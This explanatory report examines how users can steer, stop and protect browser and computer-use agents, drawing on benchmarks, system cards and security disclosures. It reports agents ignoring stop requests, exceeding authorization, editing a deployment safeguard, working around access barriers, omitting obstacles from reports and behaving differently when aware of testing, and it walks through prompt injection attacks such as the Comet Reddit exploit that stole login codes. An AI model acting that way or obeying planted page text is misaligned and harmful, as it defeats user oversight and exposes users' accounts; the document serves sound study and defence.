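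According to OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation, *Steering queue*, an ordinary message does not interrupt a command that is already running, and asking the agent in plain language to stop does not confirm that it has stopped. Recognised stop commands are handled separately, cancelling the work and reporting the outcome. Even a message that reaches the model may not stop it. In tests on server tasks reported in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), two older OpenAI models acknowledged all 20 stop requests placed in the conversation but followed none, while software that ended the agent's loop worked every time.

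OpenClaw deleted the emails with typed commands rather than by clicking on a website, so it was not acting as a browser agent here, but a browser agent could lose an instruction in the same way. Each step adds another page to its history, so a long run may need compaction, and a rule such as "ask me before you pay" could disappear if it exists only in the conversation. An approval gate in the software would still hold the payment until the user approved it. The problem of wording a stop command is easier to avoid with a stop button, though the user needs one on whatever device they have with them.

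## Mistakes and overstepping that run on without correction

Yue knew something was wrong because she was looking at her phone while OpenClaw deleted her email. But often nobody is looking, or the mistake isn't visible, and the agent keeps working from a wrong assumption.

### How one wrong assumption grows

Suppose a user writes "Organise a Japanese breakfast for Saturday, order the food and let the others know", and then goes out. The request does not say who the others are. The agent searches the user's email, finds a thread from March where three colleagues discuss a Japanese breakfast, and assumes they are the guests, but the user meant three friends.

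| Stage | What the agent does | What a correction would take at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the three colleagues for the guests | One sentence |
| 2 | Reads that one of them does not eat fish | The same sentence |
| 3 | Plans the menu around tofu | A new menu |
| 4 | Fills the basket and picks a delivery slot | A new menu and a new basket |
| 5 | Pays for the order | Cancelling, if the shop allows it, and ordering again |
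| 6 | Emails the invitations | An awkward second email to three colleagues |

The agent makes its only mistake at the first stage. It does the rest competently, and each stage fits the one before it, so comparing the basket with the menu, or the menu with the email thread, doesn't reveal the mistake. An approval gate at the checkout would show tofu, rice and miso at a reasonable price. A gate before the emails would reveal the mistake if the prompt listed the recipients, but by then the user has paid for the wrong food.

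A simple model gives an idea of how much depends on correction. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent adopts a wrong assumption at any given step, and $c$ the chance, at each later step, that somebody notices and puts it right. The chance that the agent is working from a wrong assumption after $n$ steps is then

$$\frac{p}{p+c}\left(1-(1-p-c)^n\right)$$

If nobody can correct the agent, $c$ is 0 and the chance becomes $1-(1-p)^n$, which approaches 100% as the run gets longer. With any correction, the chance levels off at $p/(p+c)$. The table below assumes that 1% of steps introduce a wrong assumption and that each step takes 13 seconds.

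| Chance of correction at each step | 7 steps (1.5 minutes) | 46 steps (10 minutes) | 185 steps (40 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 37% | 84% |
| 5% | 6% | 16% | 17% |
| 25% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Correction hardly matters on a short run, but on a long one even a user who catches a mistake only occasionally makes a large difference. The 1% is a guess, and real agents also correct some of their own mistakes, for example when a website rejects a date, though no website will reject the wrong guests. The model's assumption that every mistake is reversible is also too optimistic, because the invitations can't be taken back.

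### Failing, misreading and overstepping

If the shop rejects the card and the agent gives up, the agent has failed at the task. If it plans a breakfast for the wrong guests, it has completed a task but misread what the user wanted. If it signs the user up for a paid delivery membership to avoid a delivery fee, it has exceeded its authority, even if the membership saves money, because the user asked only for food.

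These problems call for different remedies. The agent can check whether an order went through, so better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind. A misread preference is harder to fix, because often only the user can recognise it. Overstepping is the easiest to prevent from outside, since a developer can block a kind of action without knowing the user's tastes, as Anthropic does with purchases in Claude in Chrome.

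Some cases could fit either category. The user authorized invitations, so emailing the colleagues looks like a misreading, but one could also argue that the user never gave the agent permission to write to anyone at work.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Most safety tests check for harm, so they can miss an agent that buys a delivery membership without permission if the membership saves the user money. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a test that measures overstepping whether or not it does harm. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, from sources such as forums, news reports and research papers. They turned these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including shopping, travel, finance and office work.

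They define the agent's authority separately for each task, in an "authorization contract":

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of results that would complete the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of actions outside the user's authorization. An agent that performs any action in $\mathcal{O}$ has overstepped, whether or not it completes the task. In one example, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it oversteps by using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

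Each task puts some pressure on the agent, usually ordinary pressure from the instructions or from files and messages it finds. The test environment does not block forbidden actions, but there is always a permitted way to finish the task. The agent can also ask questions of a simulated user, who answers them and refuses any proposal that goes too far.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model attempted every task in three software frameworks for agents, at both low and high reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The best combination of model, effort and framework did so in 10.5% of its runs and the worst in 26.6%.

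The 19.2% rate of overstepping that Zhang and colleagues report is a reasonable measure of how agents behave when a task invites overstepping, but it is not an estimate for browser agents in daily use. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong, and everyday tasks would invite overstepping less often, so their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one goes too far. On the other hand, they counted only the actions on each task's list, so they missed any other overstepping. The agents also worked mainly through software tools rather than by clicking on websites, and the tasks were short, with a five-minute limit.

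Whether agents completed a task was unrelated to whether they respected limits. Three of the models completed about 95% of tasks, but agents overstepped in 19.1% of all completed runs, almost the same as the overall rate. Agents sometimes overstepped and still failed the task. In one task, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was somewhere in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory outside the workspace, opened a private finance file there and kept exploring until it ran out of steps, though someone watching could have ended the search with one message.

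### What lowered the rate

The agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it did and 20.8% where it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

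The software around the model somewhat affected how often it overstepped. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 14% of runs in two of the frameworks and in 18.9% in the third.

Asking the user was associated with the clearest improvement. Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs with a question after adjusting for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. Agents asked in only 31.8% of runs, ranging from 8.3% for Gemini to 45.6% for Sonnet.

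This is an association, and part of it may come from the tasks, since an agent might ask more often when the limit is easy to see. Even if asking caused the whole difference and every agent always asked, the rate would fall only from 19.2% to 14.0%, leaving almost three-quarters of the overstepping. Presumably an agent can ask about one thing and overstep on another. The simulated user also had advantages over a real one, who may be away or may approve a bad request out of habit.

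### GPT-6 Astra in realistic workplaces

The best evidence that better models overstep less comes from GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the models in AuthorizationBench. For its September 2026 system card, OpenAI had its models use computers and browsers in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales software. It made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar files and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. It counted several kinds of misaligned outcome.

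The table shows some of the results without and with the confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask. Users get the policy by default. GPT-5.6 Terra is another model from the same generation as Sol.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Terra, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
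| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the policy, Astra's overall rate is 82% lower than that of the previous-generation Sol. With the policy, as users get it, the reduction is 63%. For transactions and data leaks, Astra with the policy is only slightly better than the older Terra with the policy, so in those two categories, telling an older model when to ask achieved almost as much as building a new one. Astra's advantage is clearer for messages to outsiders, which it sent without authorization far less often than either of the older models.

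Elsewhere, OpenAI says that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on an internal benchmark during training. That benchmark is probably a different version of the test, so the percentage should not be compared with those in the table.

OpenAI also tested whether its models stop when they run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. In each task, the right response was to respect the barrier. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to reach its goal in 64% of runs, and Astra, OpenAI's most careful model at the time, did so in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that surround its products.

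In one example from OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. The user probably wanted the changes to go live quickly, but had not asked Astra to change the safeguard.

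### After GPT-6 Astra

Progress since September has been uneven. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). This probably means both that newer models do not automatically overstep less and that OpenAI's tests work.

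OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This matters to someone who starts a run and reads only the report at the end. For example, if the shop had no fresh salmon and the agent bought frozen without mentioning it, the user wouldn't know until the groceries arrived.

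Mowshowitz also argues that a flat score means OpenAI is losing ground, because the models' tasks are getting harder and the tests more misleading. Some evidence supports his concern about the tests. In the simulation of staff coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. But when OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check would miss runs in which a model suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning.

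### Whether better models make steering unnecessary

If models keep improving this fast, users may not need to steer them. People who worry about control tend to understate the case for this.

Severe overstepping is already rare in ordinary work. In the same simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra for seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times, or in 0.06% of tasks, about half as often as Sol. Agents are also getting faster and more capable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. When an agent works faster, users lose less time if they have to discard a bad result and start again.

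Supervising a browser agent takes too much time to be worthwhile for routine tasks such as buying groceries. At the 3.0% mistake rate from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tasks, a user who watched 100 ten-minute runs would see three mistakes in almost 17 hours. If they caught two of them, they would have spent over eight hours per catch. Mistakes would presumably be rarer on ordinary tasks, so each catch would take even longer.

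User interventions can also make things worse. In InterruptBench, about one in five runs that would otherwise have succeeded failed after the user's message, though chance accounts for part of this. As agents improve, they have more successful runs to spoil, so careless interventions do more harm relative to the good they do.

All this is a convincing argument against constant watching, but a much less convincing one against giving users a way to step in, because users can ignore a text box for corrections when they don't need it. Some reasons for stepping in will also remain as models improve.

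One is that people give better agents longer tasks. In the model above, an agent that adopts a wrong assumption in 1% of steps has a 37% chance of being on the wrong track after ten uncorrected minutes. An agent that does so a fifth as often, roughly the improvement from Sol to Astra without the policy, still has a 31% chance after 40 minutes, so the longer run cancels most of the gain in reliability. OpenAI is moving toward longer tasks. In late September it added an appendix to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

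Agents are also gaining wider access, so each mistake can do more harm. An agent that can only fill a shopping basket might waste the price of a breakfast. One that controls every tab in which the user is signed in can write to the user's employer, and a single bad message may well do more harm than five shopping mistakes. A lower error rate therefore does not guarantee less total harm.

Computer use is also not yet reliable enough for the argument to apply in full. A score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 still leaves many failures, and the five models in the DynaRev test of changing web requests fully completed only 28% to 43% of their tasks. OpenAI promises further improvements to computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so these numbers will probably rise.

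Limits that the user never stated are a more lasting problem. In the AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, it looked as though someone had left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra may have realised that the targets were not real, so the 12% rate is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The difference between the two rates is more useful, because it shows that Astra was far less reliable at respecting the limit when it had to infer it than when the instructions stated it.

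Users should write more careful instructions about spending limits and forbidden websites, but nobody can list everything an agent might do. Few people ordering breakfast, for example, would think to tell the agent not to subscribe to anything.

Sometimes the user doesn't even have a preference for the agent to discover. The toothpaste buyers in Guo and colleagues' study, for example, had not yet decided on a brand. A better model might guess the brand from past orders or ask at the right moment. If it does neither, the user needs some way to tell it during the run, or has to send the toothpaste back.

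## Malicious web pages that take over an unattended task

Someone can also make a browser agent go wrong on purpose. The agent reads pages written by strangers, who can put instructions for it in those pages. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents together and can't reliably identify which parts to obey.

OpenAI gives an example on its help page for ChatGPT agent in which a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching restaurants, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website. Whoever runs that website could presumably use the code to get into the account.

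The comment is dangerous because the agent can open the user's inbox and get the code to send. Anthropic adds that browser agents can take many other actions an attacker could exploit, such as opening web addresses, filling in forms and downloading files.

### What the user can see and stop

Suppose the user starts the restaurant search and goes into a meeting. They didn't choose which pages the agent visits, so they may never see the one with the comment. By the time they come back, the attacker has the code. If the agent reports only the restaurant it found, the user may not notice anything wrong until they can't log in.

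A user who stays to watch has a better chance of stopping the attack, but still not a good one. Attackers can hide text from people, for example by making it white on a white background. Gmail opening would not look suspicious, because the user asked the agent to check their email. The first sign of trouble might be when the agent opens a message about a password reset. If it sends the code two steps later, the user may have only a few seconds to press stop.

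An agent that already has private information may need only one step to send it to an attacker. For example, the agent might read the user's calendar as part of its task, then open a malicious page with a form for the calendar's contents. Nothing looks wrong before the agent submits the form, and stopping it afterwards doesn't bring the data back. Only a check before that step, such as an approval gate, could prevent this.

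Some attacks also have effects that last after the run. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines tasks that only require reading, in which text on a page leads the agent to another site. There, the agent grants access that the task never mentioned. Websites show consent screens so that a person can decide, but here the agent decides. Stopping the run does not withdraw the access, so the user has to revoke it in their account settings.

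### The Comet disclosures of 2025

In July 2025 researchers at Brave, a browser company developing its own agent, found that Perplexity's Comet did not separate page text from the user's request. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user opens a Reddit post and clicks a button to summarise it. A comment hidden behind a spoiler tag contains instructions for the agent. Without further action from the user, the agent looks up the user's email address, triggers a one-time login code for their Perplexity account, reads the code in Gmail and posts the address and code in a reply on Reddit.

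Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests then showed that similar attacks still worked, so Brave reported the problem again.

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before launching Comet. Trail of Bits demonstrated four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from Gmail. If the audit came before the July 2025 release, Perplexity had some warning, but its changes did not prevent the similar attack that Brave found.

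More disclosures followed that autumn. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity later reassessed the problem and raised its classification. PPC Land describes "CometJacking", in which a malicious link contains commands that make Comet send out data from its memory. Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw "no security impact". Brave also found that Comet could follow instructions in screenshots, and Willison reproduces an example containing text too faint for people to see.

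Perplexity later introduced BrowseSafe, a system that detects injections. The Decoder reports that it detects 91% of attacks, so it misses about one in 11. According to Evoke Security (2025), Comet also notifies the user when it detects something suspicious.

Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, explains that conventional web security depends on strictly separating code from data. A language model does not strictly separate the two, so fixing one attack on Comet did not rule out the next.

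### The University of Washington study

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, introduced in 1995, which prevents a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another, even if one is embedded in the other. People can therefore have their bank and a dubious shop open at the same time. But an agent may be able to read both pages and copy text from one to the other, much as its user could.

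Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven products handle this. In late January and early February 2026, they built test websites and manually asked each agent to summarise pages, read embedded pages and other tabs, and type into forms. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser both with and without its Agent Mode.

| Product | Read an embedded page from another site | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
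|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Copilot in Edge, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

For the last column, the researchers openly told each agent to do what the page instructed. A "yes" therefore does not show that the agent would obey a hidden comment without being told to, and a "no" shows only that it resisted a very simple attempt.

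In the most serious finding, Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated that a page could make Atlas in Agent Mode copy text from another site's page embedded within it and submit that text through a form. The attack also worked in the other direction, so a malicious advertisement could steal text from the page around it. Gemini, Claude and Comet had enough access for the same attack, but the researchers did not find an injection that worked on them, though they were not trying to develop sophisticated ones. In all four products, the separation between websites held only if the agent resisted prompt injection.

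Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude could read passwords that the screen showed as dots. Claude could also run its own code inside web pages, which would make a successful injection particularly dangerous. The products in the last row of the table were safer largely because they could do little. Even so, Copilot read tabs from different sites without asking, while most of the others that could do this required the user's permission.

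An attack can also begin in one conversation and cause harm in another. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier chats when answering questions about new pages. Suppose an agent reads a phishing page that gives a false phone number for the user's bank. It may recognise the page as fake, but later repeat the number when the user asks how to reach the bank. Watching the first conversation would not help much, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

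The researchers gave the developers more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press, and a later University of Washington news release says Perplexity declined the report too.

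OpenAI's objection is relevant to how easily a real attacker could have succeeded, but it does not address the main criticism, that little besides the model would have stopped a successful injection from crossing between sites. Atlas has since closed, but the same question applies to OpenAI's Chrome extension, which can also act on sites where the user is signed in.

### How well models resist injection

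OpenAI published early results with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It tested the model alone, without the product's monitors, confirmations and watch mode. It based the visual-browser tests on scenarios that security testers had found while attacking the system. The table compares the model's resistance with that of the better of two Operator versions.

| Attack in the visual browser | Operator o3 | ChatGPT agent |
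|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 75% | 67% |

The restaurant attack is the third kind, because the agent has to fetch the reset code before sending it. The model failed a third of these tests and did worse than the older Operator model. The complete product was probably safer, but OpenAI did not publish a comparable score for it.

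Later models are much more resistant. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through third-party content, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. OpenAI generated these attacks with its own automated attacker and trains its models against attackers of this type, so outside tests are more informative. Anthropic also publishes results from its own browser tests and from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks.

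| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, model alone | Anthropic's browser test, 2025 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | Anthropic's browser test, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 2026 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
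| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The first two rows show how much the software around a model can matter. In the November 2025 test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic's original safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, and its improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by The Decoder. The browser test covered 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario, at 95% confidence. On the Gray Swan tests, Opus 5 looks more robust than Astra, but the two companies may have selected different attacks. Those tests also included coding and other tool use, so they do not measure browsing alone.

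Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external test. Anthropic released their successors in November.

OpenAI also tested whether an agent on a browsing task would obey messages that appeared to come from other agents. It posted the messages on a simulated message board, and they included instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not show how often it would happen in ordinary browsing.

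Even a low failure rate can be worth an attacker's time, because one malicious comment can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read the comment and 0.21% obeyed it, 21 users would be affected, compared with 377 at the earlier failure rate. These numbers are only illustrative, since a particular comment might fool every agent or none.

Benchmarks also cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In August 2026, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a new type of attack at the Black Hat conference. According to Callahan, it compromised Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge when the agent visited a malicious page, without a click from the user. Some developers declined to release a fix. The attack does not necessarily contradict Opus 5's perfect score, because the benchmark may not have included this kind of attack. Demonstrations like this one do not measure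 how often criminals attack browser agents or how many users have lost anything.

### Whether security should depend on the user

OpenAI's help page tells users to monitor ChatGPT agent and stop it immediately if something looks suspicious. There is a reasonable case for this, since OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). If some attacks get past the model, the user may be the last check, and they know whether they wanted to send anyone a reset code.

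Confirmation requests can help too. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that a browser always ask the user immediately before it sends an email, whatever the agent had planned. In the University of Washington tests, several simple injections failed because the agent asked for confirmation first.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that relying on users' attention will not work. They cite earlier security research showing that people do not reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. Attackers can make this worse by hiding their malicious text and choosing actions that fit the task.

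An alternative to detecting attacks is to limit what a misled agent can do. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection usually makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate them, and that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can use email or banking. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites an experiment in which the same agent action was submitted with broad access rights and with rights limited to the task. Whether the action went through depended on those rights, so limiting them can work even if the attack has fooled the model and nobody is watching.

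Limits like these make agents less useful, though. The restaurant search combines email, a calendar and the open web, so an agent confined to one site could not do it. Google tries to restrict Gemini in Chrome to websites related to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product they tested and also the most limited. Their paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while their project page advises only caution.

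The case against depending on users seems stronger for prompt injection. Supervision works best for mistakes that people can see, and an attacker has a strong incentive to hide the attack. Confirmation requests are still a useful backup, especially before the agent sends data.

Users can protect themselves more reliably by limiting the agent's access before the run. OpenAI advises them to enable only the apps a task needs and to log out of sensitive sites when they are done. For the group dinner, the user could type in the date and the guests' dietary needs instead of connecting an email inbox. The agent would then have no access to the reset code, even if it obeyed the malicious comment.

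## Designs and rules that let users steer a running agent

Limiting an agent's access before a run reduces the harm it can do, but it doesn't help a user who changes their mind halfway through. Researchers have built several agents that let users step in, differing mainly in when the user can act. To compare them, suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel near a conference centre, for at most €500.

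### Objecting to the next action

CowPilot, the Chrome extension from Guo and colleagues' study, highlights each action before performing it. The agent also gives a reason for the action, and goes ahead if the user doesn't object within five seconds (Ou, Huq and colleagues, *CowPilot*, 2025).

Suppose the agent highlights a flight that leaves at 5:40 in the morning, and the traveller rejects it, picks a later one by hand and presses resume. CowPilot records these clicks, and a language model translates them into the kinds of actions the agent uses and adds them to the agent's history. The agent can then move on to the hotel with the chosen flight in its history. The history doesn't include the traveller's reason for the change, so the agent may suggest another early flight for the return.

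Three of the researchers tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent's actions | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person performed only 15.2% of the actions, and the success rate was almost double that of the agent alone. It was also six points higher than that of a person working alone, but this lead is less convincing because the test was small and the users had built the system. With the much weaker Llama model, people did nearly half the work and succeeded less often than they did without an agent.

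Performing 15% of the actions also takes far more than 15% of the attention, since the person has to watch the other 85%. CowPilot acts unless the user objects within five seconds, so if the traveller looks away while it highlights "Pay now", the agent pays. An approval gate would wait until the traveller approved the payment. Five seconds to object seems fine for choosing a flight but not for paying for one.

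### Agreeing on a plan first

Microsoft's Magentic-UI moves much of the user's involvement to the start of the run. In Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues' *Magentic-UI* (2025), an employee uses the system to book a shuttle to work, and the Lisbon trip would go much the same way. The agent first asks about anything unclear, such as the departure airport, then lists its planned steps. The traveller can edit the list, for instance to use the airline's own website, and must accept it before the agent starts.

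During the run, the traveller can pause the agent, type a correction or operate the browser directly. The researchers told the agent to interrupt users as little as possible, so it asks for help only after its own attempts fail. If it needs a new plan, it asks the traveller to approve that too.

Magentic-UI also requires user approval for some actions. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button, even "Confirm booking", is a "maybe", so a language model decides whether the click needs approval.

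Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. With help from a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from steering. Another limitation is that GAIA tests question answering rather than tasks such as booking trips.

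Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI and gave it a good usability score, about 75 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Half saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket, while several wanted to approve payments, emails or subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after requesting the change. Participants had mixed success correcting the agent during the run, and one complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

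Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose first study appears to involve the same 12 people, report that several participants changed their goals after seeing some results. Four wanted more options than "accept" and "reject" when the agent asked for approval. Four also wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and let the agent continue from there. With that option, the traveller could move the flight by a day and have the agent redo only the hotel booking.

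A plan can also reassure people too much. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, and that some developers check the code less because they assume the agent followed the plan. A browser agent's plan might include a sensible step such as "Find a hotel near the conference centre", but the agent could still pick the wrong conference centre.

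### Checking every small action with software

LEASH works without a person during the run. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes how a developer divides the task into very small pieces, and the agent checks the page before and after each one. For the flight, the agent would confirm that the page has a field for the departure date, type "12 June" and read the field back. If a check fails, the agent exits.

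The researchers used LEASH to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research*. The agent checks, for example, whether the file is a PDF and whether the list of authors is complete. It writes its verdict in a spreadsheet, and a person decides whether to reject the paper. Of its first 91 verdicts, 9 were wrong. Its most common failure was not finding a button or field, after which it stopped and waited for the next run.

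Michelson and colleagues also compared LEASH with Comet on a copy of the journal's website with five sample papers. LEASH judged every paper correctly in all three of its runs. Comet judged every paper correctly in one run, was 60% accurate in another, and never finished the third. In that run, while signed in with elevated rights, it made up six web addresses and tried to call the site's API. The comparison is only illustrative, because the researchers had designed LEASH's program for this task, whereas Comet got a single prompt.

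LEASH's checks would detect a date in the wrong field, but not a hotel in a neighbourhood the traveller dislikes. They also cover only what the agent should do, and Michelson and colleagues leave rules about what it must not do, such as clicking "Reject", to future work. Somebody also has to write the program, which makes sense for a journal that had received 757 verdicts by late February 2026 but hardly for a single trip. A company that books thousands of trips might find it worthwhile.

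### Editing the outcome

TaskVM, a prototype presented in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), lets the user edit the intended result instead of the agent's steps. It shows the value the user wants next to the one currently on the screen, and the user can mark other facts as protected. The traveller could change the hotel's check-out date to 15 June and protect the flight. The agent would then change the date on the hotel's website, and a separately prompted model would check new screenshots to see whether the date has changed and the flight has not.

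TaskVM also discards actions that the model proposed before the user's latest correction. The software raises a counter each time the user revises the task and rejects any action proposed under an earlier number. It cannot take back an action it has already sent to the website.

TaskVM met all the requirements in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent using the same model. That difference could easily be due to chance. TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, compared with four for the ordinary agent. When asked to undo its work, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six tests. The ordinary agent, which had no undo function, restored it in none of three.

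In a study with 37 people, participants trusted TaskVM more and felt more able to recover from mistakes with it than with a chat interface. The researchers replayed the same results in both interfaces, so the added trust came from the interface, not from better work by the agent. More trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the agent too little.

### Drafts, limits and delays

Other designs need much less attention from the user. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution. For the trip, the agent would enter the passenger details and stop at the payment page, where the traveller reads everything and pays. Claude in Chrome already works like this for purchases, and users of ChatGPT's extension can ask it for a draft.

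Drafts also have drawbacks. The fare may rise while the traveller is in a meeting, and a half-finished form can disappear. In browser tests reported in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), reopening a closed tab could recover the text in a plain text box but lose the contents of a richer editor in the same browser.

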